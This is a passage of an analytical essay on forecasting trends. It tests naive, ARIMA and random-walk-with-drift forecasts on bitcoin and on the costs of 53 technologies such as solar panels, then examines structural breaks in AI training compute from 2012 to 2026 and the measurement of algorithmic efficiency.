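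The slowdown in growth explains more. The fitted power law rises an average of 2.6-fold a year between August 2010 and January 2024, but only 1.4-fold in the following year. A forecaster who extended the historical average growth rate from January 2024 would predict about 3 times the curve's value after two years. From January 2014, the forecast would be about 6 times the curve's value. The naive forecast, which assumes no growth, avoided this error and did better than the random walk with drift at every horizon.

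The usual claim about ARIMA and bitcoin is partly right, but for different reasons than those usually given. From one day to one month ahead, ARIMA is not measurably more accurate than the naive forecast. Over one or two years it fails because it projects a growth rate from the wrong period. A drift averaged over the whole history is too high once growth has slowed, and that part of the failure does come from a change in the process. The far larger errors of automatic ARIMA come from double differencing, which would have ruined its two-year forecasts even if the process had never changed.

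## Cost trends in 53 technologies

The random walk with drift did worse on bitcoin than the naive forecast at every horizon. Farmer and Lafond tested the same model on the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and polystyrene. They treat it as a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year and the percentage differs between technologies. Their full model is the ARIMA(0,1,1) with a constant, in which shocks spill over into the next year:

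y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + ε_t + θε_(t−1)

Here y is the natural log of the inflation-adjusted cost, so a drift μ of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year.

Farmer and Lafond collected whatever yearly cost data they could find, which covered 66 technologies and came mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. The series run from 8 to 79 years, and many have only 15 or 20 points. They dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the remaining 53. The others include computer hardware, energy technologies, DNA sequencing, milk and beer.

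### Predicted and actual errors

Farmer and Lafond ran a walk-forward test on each series. From each starting year, they extended the average of the latest five yearly changes for up to 20 years, which gave 6,391 forecasts. To pool the errors across technologies, they divided each one by the technology's yearly noise K, the standard deviation of its yearly changes. If the model is right, the forecast errors for milk and transistors should then grow with the forecast horizon along the same curve.

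The errors grew at about the predicted rate, but with independent shocks (θ = 0) the predicted squared errors were about half as large as the actual ones. With θ set to 0.63 for every technology, the two matched at nearly all twenty horizons. The distribution of the pooled errors then also matched the predicted one. The table shows the errors the formula implies for a technology with yearly noise of 10%.

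| Years ahead | Typical error, 5 yearly changes, θ = 0 | Typical error, 5 yearly changes, θ = 0.63 | Typical error, 16 yearly changes, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.1 | factor of 1.1 | factor of 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it made the errors match, so the match is less impressive than if they had fixed the number beforehand. Still, a single number might easily have failed to work for all twenty horizons.

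The θ estimated from the individual series is much lower, about 0.25 on average. Even that may be an artefact, since many of the costs are yearly averages. Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging a random walk over successive periods makes neighbouring changes correlated, and the correlation he found corresponds to a θ of about 0.27. Much of the extra error may therefore come from something other than ordinary spillover.

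Using θ to adjust the forecasts themselves improved them by only a few percent, even one year ahead. As with bitcoin, the simplest ARIMA models were nearly as accurate as more complex ones. Farmer and Lafond also report that one of these simple models, the random walk with drift, was more accurate on average than a fixed trend line fitted by regression on time, especially at short horizons.

### The ratio of drift to noise

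A forecaster can know the size of the likely errors and still do no better than the naive forecast. Whether the drift helps depends on how large it is relative to the noise. If shocks are independent, the expected squared errors h years ahead are

naive forecast: K²h + μ²h²

random walk with drift: K²h + K²h²/m

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The naive forecast misses the whole drift, while the other forecast misses only the error in estimating it. The random walk with drift therefore wins if

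|μ|/K > 1/√m

Extrapolating a trend estimated from five yearly changes is more accurate on average than predicting no change if the ratio of drift to noise exceeds 0.45. With 33 yearly changes, the ratio need only exceed 0.17. These thresholds are the same however far ahead the forecast looks, although the difference in accuracy varies. Positively correlated shocks raise the thresholds somewhat. All but a few of the 53 technologies have ratios above 0.45.

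The table gives some of Farmer and Lafond's estimates and adds bitcoin, using the daily figures in Kareem and Aue's data. The last column gives the time, (K/μ)², that the expected change takes to become as large as a typical random move.

| Series | Drift per year, in natural logs | Yearly noise | Ratio | Years until drift equals noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
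| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 16 |
| Bitcoin, to February 2020 | +0.66 | 0.71 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Bitcoin's ratio of drift to noise is higher than that of solar panels, which counts against the idea that traded prices simply have too little drift. The ratio depends on the unit of time, because drift builds up faster than noise. Bitcoin's ratio is 0.05 per day but 0.9 per year. Most bitcoin studies forecast days or weeks ahead, while studies of technology forecast years ahead.

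That doesn't explain why the random walk with drift failed on bitcoin over two years. One reason is that a typical yearly shock multiplies or divides the price of bitcoin by 2, but moves the price of solar panels by only about 16%. The other reason is that bitcoin's past drift was a poor guide to its future drift, and a high ratio helps a forecaster only if the drift continues. Traders who expect bitcoin to rise can buy it now, which raises today's price and removes the expected rise. Buyers can't do the same to an expected fall in the cost of solar panels, because nobody can buy next year's cheaper panel today.

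### Solar panels after 2013

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar panels from 2013, when it was $0.82 per watt of capacity. With μ = −0.10, the median forecast for 2019, in 2013 dollars, was

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 6) = $0.45

The interval is calculated from K = 0.15, θ = 0.63 and 33 yearly changes. These values give a standard deviation of 0.53 for the log price six years ahead, and a 95% range of $0.16 to $1.29. For 2024, the median was $0.27 and the range was $0.06 to $1.28.

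Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* gives the 2019 price as $0.38 in that year's dollars, which is about $0.34 in 2013 dollars. *PV panel prices just keep on sliding* (2026), a blog post using Our World in Data's figures, gives the 2024 price as 0.2% of the 1975 price after inflation, which is roughly $0.20 in 2013 dollars. Both prices were about a quarter below the median forecast, while the naive forecast was 2.4 times the actual price in 2019 and about 4 times in 2024.

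The comparison is inexact because Farmer and Lafond used average selling prices from consulting firms, while, from 2010 onward, Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) uses benchmark prices for panels sold in Europe. This difference could account for much of the remaining gap. The intervals were also so wide that the forecast could hardly have failed. The 2024 interval spans a factor of 22, and the model gave an 8% chance that panels would cost more than in 2013.

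Solar costs may be levelling off. Panel prices fell steeply between 2022 and 2025, then stayed relatively stable into early 2026, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. The International Renewable Energy Agency's (IRENA) *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026) found that electricity from new solar plants cost $44 per megawatt-hour in both 2024 and 2025. That cost had fallen by 89% since 2010, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*, or about 14% a year. If the cost of solar electricity is as noisy as panel prices, a flat year is only one standard deviation from the trend, so it is weak evidence of a structural break. But IRENA expects costs to fall more slowly until 2035 than they did in the past decade.

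### Moore's law and Wright's law

Under Moore's law, costs depend only on time. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by the same percentage. According to Our World in Data, the world's solar capacity doubled about 21 times between 1976 and 2019, and the price of panels fell 280-fold, or 24% per doubling.

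*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) reports a walk-forward test of six such rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based on annual production, which represents economies of scale, did worse at short horizons. A rule that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the paper leaves it out of the final ranking.

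The similarity between the two laws has a simple explanation, which Sahal gave in 1979. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r and costs fall at a steady rate, each law implies the other:

fall in cost per year = Wright exponent × r

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated a Wright exponent of 0.38 for solar panels and growth in cumulative production of 0.318 a year, in natural logs. Multiplying them gives 0.121, which matches the yearly fall in price that they measured directly. Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly even when annual production doesn't. If annual production grows by 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production varies only about a fifth as much as that of annual production.

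Lafond and colleagues then compared Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies, using differenced versions of both and windows of five yearly changes. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the actual future production, which no real forecaster would know.

The predictions of Wright's law and Moore's law would differ more if the growth rate of production changed. If cumulative solar production grew half as fast, Wright's law would predict that the yearly fall in price would also halve, from about 12% to 6%, while Moore's law would still predict 12% until new data came in. The trend in cost over time can therefore break while the relation between cost and production holds. Few of the available series test this, because production mostly grew steadily. It is also uncertain whether higher production causes costs to fall, since cheaper products sell more, which itself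 raises production.

A forecaster using Wright's law also needs a forecast of production, which may be the harder part. As an illustration, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated solar energy's growth since 1983 and found that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. On that path, its share in 2025 would have been about 11%. *PV panel prices just keep on sliding* puts solar's share of the world's electricity in 2025 at 8.7%, which is 3 or 4% of all energy if electricity accounts for about 40% of the total. The extrapolation was therefore too high by a factor of about 3, a much larger error than for panel prices.

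By contrast, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds that experts' energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for cutting emissions.

Nagy and colleagues made their own solar forecast in 2013 by fitting a fixed trend line to data from 1977 to 2009 and extending it. Costs had recently risen above the line, so the forecast began with a sharp drop back to it. They expected electricity from home systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, and electricity from large plants to cost about a third less. Interpolating between those years gives about 2.6 cents for large plants in 2024. The actual cost was 4.3 cents, according to IRENA (2025), or roughly 3 cents in 2009 dollars. The rise in costs had been temporary, as expected if costs follow a fixed trend line.

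### Breaks and discarded technologies

Farmer and Lafond did not test for structural breaks. They mention several clear examples in their data but treat them as part of the forecast errors. This is reasonable for judging how wrong forecasts tend to be, but makes it hard to tell how much of the error comes from breaks.

θ may partly reflect structural breaks. Suppose that after each forecast the technology's pace changed by half of K, the standard deviation of its yearly noise. With a window of five changes and independent shocks, the squared error twenty years ahead would double, from 100K² to 200K², which is about the gap that Farmer and Lafond closed by raising θ. But the squared error one year ahead would rise by only a fifth, and their errors were larger than expected at short horizons too, so breaks of this kind can't be the whole explanation. Lafond and colleagues found that the best-matching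 correlation varied with window length and forecast horizon, which they take as a sign that the process changes over time or that the model is wrong in some other way.

Large changes of pace also appear to be uncommon. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 yearly changes, roughly as they should if the drift were constant. If large changes of pace were frequent, old data would mislead, and longer windows would eventually make forecasts worse. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data for windows longer than 16 changes. At horizons beyond eleven years, however, there were signs that costs fell more slowly than forecast, though few series are long enough to show it. Bitcoin's growth also fell short of its historical average.

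The choice of data probably made breaks look rarer than they are. Many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they stop just before the oil shock of 1973, which raised the cost of the raw materials for plastics and many other chemicals. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias because the database draws on published studies of experience curves, and researchers are more likely to draw such a curve for a product that became cheaper.

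Dropping the 13 technologies without a significant fall in cost added to this bias. Farmer and Lafond tested for significance using each whole series, including the years they would later forecast, which a real forecaster could not have done. The test also compares the drift with its standard error, and almost the same comparison determines whether the random walk with drift beats the naive forecast. The test therefore tends to keep the technologies on which the method works. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then rose for ten would probably have failed the test, so the results would not have included its break.

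The 13 include crude oil, petrol, maize and cane sugar, all heavily traded commodities. Nuclear electricity is also among them, but because its cost had a clear upward trend, of about 13% a year. For a series with no trend, extending the average of five yearly changes would make the expected squared error ten years ahead three times that of the naive forecast.

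## Training compute, 2012 to 2026

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. One company can raise it tenfold by spending ten times as much, whereas the cost of solar panels falls through the work of a whole industry. Training compute can therefore grow very fast while budgets are small, but its growth has to slow once they are large.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

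OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. The series began with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and ran to late 2017, when AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero took more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a 7-fold increase over the same period.

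The measurements were fairly good, because researchers still published how they trained their models. OpenAI usually counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. If a paper lacked those details, they used the hardware instead:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved

AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, training took 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations, compared with 4.9 × 10¹⁷ from the direct count. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 or 3, a small error next to a 300,000-fold rise.

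OpenAI didn't make a dated forecast. It expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought the trend could last several more years and that being confident of an early end would be a mistake.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated that the trend line stood at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. The table extends the line from there at the same rate. The last column gives the error of a naive forecast that the record would stay at AlphaGo Zero's 1.5 × 10²³ operations.

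The figure for GPT-3 comes from Lohn and Musser. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives the 2022 record, and Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives the figure for GPT-4. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Evidence for 2026 is sparse. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the largest models of that year.

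| Date | 3.4-month trend line | Largest known model | Line too high by a factor of | Naive forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 5.5 | 2 |
| January 2022 | 9 × 10²⁵ | about 10²⁴ | 90 | 7 |
| March 2023 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 80 | 130 |
| February 2025 | 1.9 × 10²⁹ | about 2 × 10²⁶ (GPT-4.5) | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| December 2026 | 1.5 × 10³¹ | perhaps a few times 10²⁶ | tens of thousands | thousands |

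The naive forecast was closer than the trend line in 2020 and 2022. The trend line was slightly closer in 2023 and 2025, but by then both were too far off to be useful.

A random walk with drift would have done even worse than the fixed trend line in this case, because it starts from the latest value, which was AlphaGo Zero's. Lohn and Musser's figure implies that the trend line was at about 3 × 10²¹ operations when AlphaGo Zero came out, a fiftieth of what AlphaGo Zero used. A forecast that started from AlphaGo Zero and grew at the same rate as the line would have been about 280 times too high for GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero was an unusual project that used most of its compute to simulate games, so its total was a poor predictor of the compute used for the next large model.

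### Why the pace could not last

OpenAI attributed the growth partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results on its chart used one to eight graphics chips. A later experiment on the chart, which automated the design of neural networks, used 800 for 28 days. Going from two chips to 800 takes better software and a budget that a large technology company can easily afford, but another 400-fold increase takes 320,000 chips.

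Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, suggests a similar explanation. Until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the available computing power, so developers could scale them up quickly by using more of it. Experiments beyond roughly 10²² operations required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI is not confident in this account, but it fits the timing.

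The limit was also closer than OpenAI concluded in 2018, when it estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. If compute grows 11.5-fold a year at a constant price, a $5 million hardware bill reaches $1 trillion in five years. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it takes a little under six. Even a developer with the world's entire hardware budget would therefore have fallen behind the trend by about 2024.

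Less than two months after OpenAI described the trend, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth astoundingly fast and examined what would happen if it continued. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest runs had not doubled between 2018 and 2021, although the trend implied about ten doublings. Lyzhov concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it.

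Lohn and Musser estimated when training would become too expensive for the trend to continue. At Google's cloud prices, a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train. The cost would match the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, pass the yearly cost of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy, by October 2024, and exceed US gross domestic product in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, it would still exceed GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

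They therefore expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest, and thought that a slowdown might already have begun. (They also wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, although GPT-3 was 5.5 times below the line by their own figures.)

Lohn and Musser based this forecast of a structural break on prices and budgets, which a model of the series' past would not include. The forecast was right about the old pace but could not predict the new one. They expected progress to rely more on better algorithms and applications than on scaling up compute. GPT-4 was released fourteen months after their report and was trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest models of early 2022.

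### Three eras and a disputed group of large models

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 notable AI systems from 1952 to 2022, about three times as many as earlier studies used. They divided this period into three eras, the last two of which overlap.

| Period and models | Number of models | Doubling time in months (95% range) | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) | 1.5 |
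| 2010–2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) | 4.3 |
| September 2015–2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.3 |

Sevilla and colleagues dated the break to 2010 from the history of the field rather than estimating it from the data, which showed a clear change in pace but no clear date for it. By 2010, researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips and getting competitive results in handwriting and speech recognition. Many people date the deep learning era to AlexNet in 2012, but starting there barely changes the doubling time for all models, from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

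The third era is less well established. Sevilla and colleagues first chose by eye the models that looked unusually large for their date, then looked for a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. The threshold they settled on was a log compute at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for the time. Lowering it to 0.54 raised the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32, but lengthened the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

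AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, affected the estimated doubling time more than the threshold did. Among models that set a new record for compute after 2016, the doubling time was 7.5 months without these two systems. With them, it was 8.5 months in one part of the paper and about a year in another. Each estimate is based on fewer than ten models.

Sevilla and colleagues also repeated OpenAI's analysis with their own data. From AlexNet to AlphaZero, a December 2017 successor to AlphaGo Zero, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's figure for that period was about right. When they left out the large-scale models, the doubling time rose to 4.5 months. They think OpenAI had fitted a single trend to both ordinary research projects and a new group of flagship projects with far bigger budgets. AlphaGo Zero, for example, cost $35 million by one outside estimate.

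If so, OpenAI mistook a one-time jump in compute for faster growth. Suppose compute had doubled every 5.7 months throughout, but had also jumped 100-fold at one point between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Comparing those two systems would give a doubling time of 3.5 months. Anyone who extrapolated that rate would be assuming another 100-fold jump every five years.

The same data also fit a single trend that slowed after 2017, and Sevilla and colleagues said the slower growth of large-scale models might be noise. They made no forecast, but extending their large-scale trend would have given estimates that were too low, the opposite of OpenAI's error. The fitted line reached 8 × 10²³ operations in early 2022. Doubling every 9.9 months, it would have reached 2 × 10²⁴ when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a tenth of GPT-4's estimated compute. When Google released Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the line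 would have been too low by a factor of 13. The estimates are too low partly because the line runs through the middle of the large-scale group, and these two models were at the top of it.

### Four to five times a year

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. The compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% range of 3.7 to 4.6. The estimate for the period after the 2022 paper alone was 4.4, but the range was 1.5 to 11.8, because a growth rate is hard to estimate from two years of scattered data points.

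Epoch AI also replaced the hand-picked group of large models with frontier models, defined more simply as those among the ten largest when they came out. Compute for these models grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period. This time the analysts searched for a break, trying every date that left at least ten models on each side and keeping the one with the lowest BIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters. Allowing a change of slope lowered the BIC by 21 for frontier models and raised it by 6 for notable models as a whole. Growth in frontier compute had slowed to 4.2-fold a year, but there was no clear change in the trend for all notable models.

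The best estimate for the date of the break was January 2018, four months before OpenAI published its trend, though any date from late 2016 to mid-2019 was plausible. Epoch AI again excluded the two AlphaGo systems. Including them lowers the growth rate after the break to 3.3. Strong evidence for the change of slope came six years after it happened. Lyzhov noticed the slowdown after about three years, and a year later Sevilla and colleagues still could not rule out noise.

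Epoch AI recommended growth of 4 to 5 times a year as a baseline for the near future and checked that rate against past models. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-3, the largest model would have used 1 × 10²⁵ operations when GPT-4 came out and 4 × 10²⁵ when Gemini Ultra did. The two models actually used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵.

That agreement makes the extrapolation look more accurate than it was, since the growth rate came partly from the models it was meant to predict. Epoch AI also gave the rates an analyst would have found in June 2020, which were 3.2 for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. For Gemini Ultra, three and a half years later, the lower rate gives a forecast about 3 times too low, and the higher rate gives one about 5 times too high. These errors are large, but the 2018 line was almost 200 times too high at the same date. An analyst would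 probably have preferred the frontier rate, which did worse because most of its data came from before the break.

Later updates changed the figures only slightly. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth in the training compute of notable models at 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth for frontier models since 2020 at 4.8-fold a year and attributes about a third of it to longer training runs. Runs are unlikely to last much longer than a year, so this source of growth will run out. Growth would then fall to a little under 3-fold a year unless hardware expanded faster.

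### GPT-5 and the move away from pretraining

By 2025, however, the models trained with the most compute were often not the best ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its compute. Growth of 5-fold a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. Training compute for the largest models kept growing at about that pace, but some of them, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than smaller rivals.

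GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest departure from the trend in training compute. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue that pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

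The reason was a change in how developers trained their models. Post-training follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. Until 2024, post-training typically used about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining. The first reasoning models appeared in September of that year. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let developers cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind.

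It was therefore cheaper to improve a small model than to build a bigger one, even though bigger models still performed better. Tmychow compared GPT-4.5 with a scaling relationship fitted to Meta's Llama 3 models and found that it performed about as well as expected for its size, or better. But it was expensive to run. *GPT 4.5*, by Lockwood, lists its price per word fragment at 15 times that of the smaller GPT-4o for input and 10 times for output. High running costs are a particular problem for reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps. Writing these steps uses inference compute, the compute needed to run a finished model, which no measure of training compute includes.

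Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale up compute for the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and further increases would then raise the total substantially. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Developers mostly keep such figures secret, so outsiders can't easily check the prediction.

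### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Anthropic has since disclosed more about its training compute than most developers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

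If training compute had grown 4- to 5-fold a year after GPT-4, the largest model of December 2026 would have used between 3.5 × 10²⁷ and 8 × 10²⁷ operations. Most Claude models therefore used at most 1/35 of the compute in Epoch AI's baseline.

That comparison exaggerates the break, since the baseline describes the largest models and Kaplan's statement is about most of one company's models. Nesov notes that the company's largest, such as Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Anthropic may also be unusual. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. Still, if Nesov's figure for Fable is roughly right, even that model was at less than a tenth of the baseline by the end of 2026. The growth of the largest training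 runs has probably slowed again, but the evidence is much weaker than for the slowdown of 2018.

#### Errors in the estimates

Some of the gap between Claude and the trend may come from how compute is estimated rather than from a change in the models. In 2018 OpenAI could count operations from published designs, but outsiders now work backwards from prices, chip numbers and guesses about how efficiently a company uses its hardware. Nesov had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in pretraining. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov halved the estimate of the hardware behind them, from the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to 25,000, and revised several other assumptions.

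An error that multiplies every year's estimate by the same factor doesn't change the measured growth rate, but a growing error does. If outside estimates had been accurate in 2022 but 4 times too high by 2026, the error would have inflated measured growth by a factor of 1.4 a year, so measured growth of 4.4-fold a year would really have been 3.1-fold. No statistical test for breaks could have detected this, because the estimates would still have followed a straight line. Kaplan's statement doesn't establish when the overestimates began or how large they were at other companies.

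#### A changed meaning

Operation counts have also become harder to interpret. In 2018 OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever its numerical precision. Chips can usually do 8-bit arithmetic at least twice as fast as 16-bit, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can double the count on the same hardware in the same time. Epoch AI also points out that when a large model writes the text used to train a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller one's total.

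The relation between compute and ability has also changed. In 2024 Epoch AI called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count compute trends among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value, because these trends follow from the economics of hardware. McCandlish now says that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. A forecaster in 2023 who knew that the next leading models would use less than 3 times GPT-4's compute would have wrongly expected little progress.

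### Spending and chips

Growth in AI spending and hardware slowed much less than growth in the compute used for the best models' final training runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) finds that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs, with the price of the chips spread over their useful life, rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (95% range 2.0 to 3.1). This is far slower than the 2018 trend required, and a company with growing revenue and investment can sustain it for longer.

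Total spending also kept rising when final training runs shrank. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, when GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. This 1.8-fold increase is slightly below the earlier growth in the cost of the largest runs, but the two series measure different things, and two yearly figures (one of them a projection) can't show whether total spending stayed on trend.

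The supply of chips kept growing quickly too. The largest training clusters grew from about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2022 to about 100,000 of the faster H100s in 2024, a 14-fold rise in computing speed, or 3.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* attributes about 40% of the earlier growth in frontier training compute to more chips, and the rest to faster chips and longer runs. In September 2025 Epoch AI reported that companies were still building infrastructure while training runs grew more slowly, leaving them more spare capacity for a large run later.

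Forecasts of total compute are less exposed to sudden breaks than forecasts of the next model's training compute, because companies can quickly change how they divide their compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest went to final training runs and serving users. If a company doubles its total compute but cuts the share for its main training run from 30% to 10%, that run shrinks by a third. A research team can change that share in a few months, while a new data centre takes years to plan and build. A fall in investment or a shortage of chips could still cause a sudden break in total compute.

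## Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms can improve a model without more training compute. Researchers express these gains as algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. If a new method needs half the compute of an old one for the same test score, efficiency has doubled.

Researchers can't observe gains in algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually infer them from the improvement that remains after subtracting the expected effect of extra compute. Any error in that expected effect therefore carries over into the efficiency estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of economic growth that labour and capital don't explain.

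### Holding performance fixed

The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to choose a level of performance and find the least compute that reaches it at different dates. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this with ImageNet, a benchmark in which models label photographs. Their target was the 79.1% accuracy that AlexNet achieved in 2012 with five guesses per photograph. By 2019, EfficientNet could match it with 1/44 of the compute. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, somewhat faster than under Moore's law.

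The figure depends on details that have little to do with algorithms. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also adjusted how quickly the later networks' learning rates fell during training, which often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

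The choice of target can matter even more. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so progress looks slow. They may be unable to reach a hard target with any realistic amount of compute, which makes progress look enormous. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that this choice could change the estimated pace about tenfold. Hernandez and Brown tried one harder target, which made little difference and gave a halving time of 17 months.

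### Adding time to a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula for how performance improves with compute, model size or data. Researchers can add a term for the date and fit the formula to many models at once. In simplified form,

performance = a + b ln(compute) + g × year

One year of better algorithms then improves performance as much as multiplying compute by e^(g/b), and the compute needed for a given performance halves every (b/g) ln 2 years. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a more elaborate version to published ImageNet results. Their estimates of 0.154 for b and 0.159 for g imply a halving time of 0.67 years, or 8 months, close to their headline figure of 9 months (95% range 4 to 25).

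Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the method to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word of a text, and fitted

L = (A/N^α) e^(−α′t) + (B/D^β) e^(−β′t)

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), D is the amount of training text and t is the date. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so reducing either N or D reduces compute. For example, if the parameters and text needed each halved every 17 months, the compute needed would halve every 8.5 months.

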